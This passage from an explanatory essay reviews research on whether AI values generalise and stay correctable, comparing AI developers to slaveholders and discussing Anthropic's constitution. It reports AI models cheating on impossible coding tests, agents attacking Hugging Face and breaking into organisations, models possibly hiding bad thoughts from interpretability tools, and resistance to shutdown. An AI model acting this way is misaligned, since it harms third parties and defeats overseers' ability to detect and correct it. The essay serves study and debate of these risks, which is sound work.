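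Their most informative experiment used only conversations about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On the impossible coding problems, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%, a large gain, though it still cheated a lot. The team also trained a model on the broader set of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten tests, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the topics.

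The improvement also held up fairly well when the researchers pushed the models to behave badly. When they told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. They then trained models to give bad medical advice, which usually makes a model worse in general. On a broad test of misalignment, the version with beneficial training lost only 0.08, against 0.36 for the comparison model. This second result is weaker evidence because the comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, and a large amount of any reinforcement learning may make behaviour harder to change.

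These results are evidence against the idea that good behaviour never generalises beyond its training examples. They are weaker evidence against step 2 of Yudkowsky's argument, because every test measures behaviour, and different values can produce the same behaviour. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this in 2026 by giving two models different documents explaining why an AI should prefer certain cheeses. One set appealed to affordability and the other to favouring American products. Both models then had identical training on which cheeses to prefer, but afterwards each generalised towards the value in its own documents.

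The developers could have predicted the difference because they had caused it, but an observer who saw only the cheese training could not. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's premise. It also gives some reason to doubt his pessimism, since explaining the reasons for a rule seems to influence which values a model learns from it. OpenAI's stories may have had so little effect because OpenAI followed them with training on mathematics and code, whereas Anthropic followed its documents with training on matching behaviour. However, a result about cheese preferences may not extend to a model's willingness to be switched off.

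### Is an AI like a slaveholder?

Slave owners bore little of the harm they did, which supports Yudkowsky in one important respect. An AI system's bad values may also mostly harm people who neither built it nor paid for it. A landlord might like an assistant that writes misleading letters to tenants. The tenants can complain to the AI company, but its staff can blame misuse, and they have a financial reason to do so.

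In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

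A company can find and publish evidence that its systems were attacked, but a person may never notice that a chatbot has gradually talked them into a worse opinion. Animals, and digital minds if they can suffer, have no way to complain.

Punishment can also distort the evidence about an AI system's values, as it did when slaves told strangers they were happy. If raters mark down a model for admitting to a fault, training will make such admissions rarer whether or not the fault goes away. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about tools for reading a model's internal workings. If developers train a model until the tool stops finding bad thoughts, the model may have fewer of them, or it may have ones the tool can't detect.

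But developers have powers over a model that no abolitionist had over a planter. They can copy it, change one thing and compare the two versions, as both OpenAI teams did. They can also question it thousands of times in private and retrain it when they dislike the answers, without buying out owners or fighting a war. If the faults remain, they can replace it within months. These powers make correction far easier than it was in 1833, at least while the model can't resist.

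Models also learn from a record that includes moral reform. The son of a Jamaican planter might grow up without hearing an enslaved person speak freely, while a language model may have been trained on books by Olaudah Equiano, Mary Prince and Frederick Douglass, who had all been enslaved. That record also includes the planters' replies, and the reformers' books deal mainly with wrongs that people have since recognised. A model can learn from these books how people came to recognise a wrong, which might help it notice another, but this is harder to learn than that slavery was wrong.

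The power to inspect and retrain AI systems helps only when the people in charge think something needs correcting. The comparison with slavery is most worrying here. The closest counterpart of the slaveholder may be the company rather than the model, since the company profits from the system and decides which complaints to act on. A Virginia planter who could retrain his overseer would have used that power to get more tobacco. British abolitionists lost many votes in Parliament but could try again the next year. Yudkowsky thinks there may be no second try with a very capable AI system, because its first serious failure could kill everyone.

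### Learning from nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to train AI systems to learn from history how values change. They worried that systems trained on present-day opinion would pass today's moral blind spots back to their users. This could cause value lock-in, where one set of values becomes so entrenched that it is very hard to correct later.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and speeches from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two language models of different sizes on that century's texts, 18 in all, to stand in for the people of the time. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers based on its answers to 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas. An AI then learns from the answers of each century's stand-in, in chronological order.

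The group compared two approaches. In one, the AI is simply retrained on each century's preferences. In the other, the group forecasts the next preferences from past changes and trains the AI on the forecast. If *v*ₙ is the strength of a preference in century *n*, a straight-line forecast is

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + (v_n - v_{n-1}).$$

The table shows each approach's best score across two standard training methods. Higher is better, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.

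| Task | What the AI has to do | Keeping up | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Match the values of the current century | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | Come close to the values of later centuries | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Coevolve | Influence people's values without holding back change | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Forecasting barely improved results, even on the task designed for it. Straight-line forecasts did worse than either keeping up with values as they changed or forecasting with a more complicated curve. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values poorly. One likely reason is that they started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text, so even the model representing the thirteenth century had been trained on a great deal of twenty-first-century writing. The historical texts are also overwhelmingly in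 English, and few record the views of people who couldn't write.

Two of the group's three tasks reward an AI for coming closer to later values, which treats whatever came next as an improvement, even though the group says it makes no assumptions about the direction of moral progress. A better data set would not fix this deeper problem. An AI that extended the trend in American law in 1925 would have recommended more forced sterilisation, and one that extended the growth of the slave trade in the 1780s would have recommended more slave ships. Campaigners changed those trends by arguing against them. An AI that learned how people came to object might be more useful than one that predicted the average opinion of the next century.

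### When people hear their own opinions back

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as a population's entrenchment in confident false beliefs and trace it to a feedback loop combined with too much trust. A model learns from what people say, people learn from the model, and each takes the other's agreement as new evidence.

A simple case shows how this can create certainty out of nothing. Suppose people think a false claim is 60% likely to be true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model learns this opinion from them and repeats it. If they treat every repetition as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, then after *n* rounds

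$$\text{odds} = 1.5^{\,n+1}.$$

After ten rounds the odds are about 86 to 1, so people are almost 99% sure, though nobody has learned anything about the world. If they realised that the model was only repeating their views, they would still be 60% sure.

The group's simulations ended in lock-in, but the variety of opinions began to shrink well before that, so falling variety could be a useful early warning. The researchers then looked for this decline in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. They describe this as evidence "partially supporting the hypothesis".

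That modest description is appropriate, because people may use a new version for different tasks, such as more programming, and then discuss fewer concepts without having changed any opinion. A fall in variety also doesn't show that a false belief has become impossible to dislodge. Variety of opinion can fall because people correct an error, as it did when most chemists dropped phlogiston. National values have also diverged on many questions since the 1980s, so any pull towards uniformity would have to overcome other forces. Still, the danger is plausible, particularly for moral questions. A chatbot trained on respectable opinion in 1700 would have told its users that slavery was normal, and the few Quakers who disagreed would have had to argue with it as well as with their neighbours.

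### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic tries to keep the values of its Claude models open to correction through what it calls a constitution, a long document on how the models should think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, the company says that parts of the document will probably look mistaken later, perhaps badly so, and that it intends to revise them. The company also asks Claude to own up to its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety.

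The constitution also addresses the risk that training could give Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude. Anthropic therefore asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement when the two conflict. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to the people legitimately overseeing it, sabotage their work or try to escape retraining. Anthropic also says it wants to hear where Claude disagrees with the constitution. It does not treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude was trained on it.

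This is a sensible response to Yudkowsky's argument, since it does not rely on getting the values right the first time. But getting a model to follow it is hard. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be switched off but would not try to make that happen. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that openness to correction was still one of the weaker traits of recent models.

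The more serious objection is that Anthropic controls the correction. It writes the constitution, trains the model on it, and decides which criticisms justify a revision. The people a mistake would harm have no vote in these decisions. Claude's right to refuse gives them some protection, but a company that disliked the refusals could train Claude to stop refusing. Those in charge of correction can also use it to suppress correct views, as Soviet authorities did in 1948 when they made seven of the eight scientists who had defended genetics back down.
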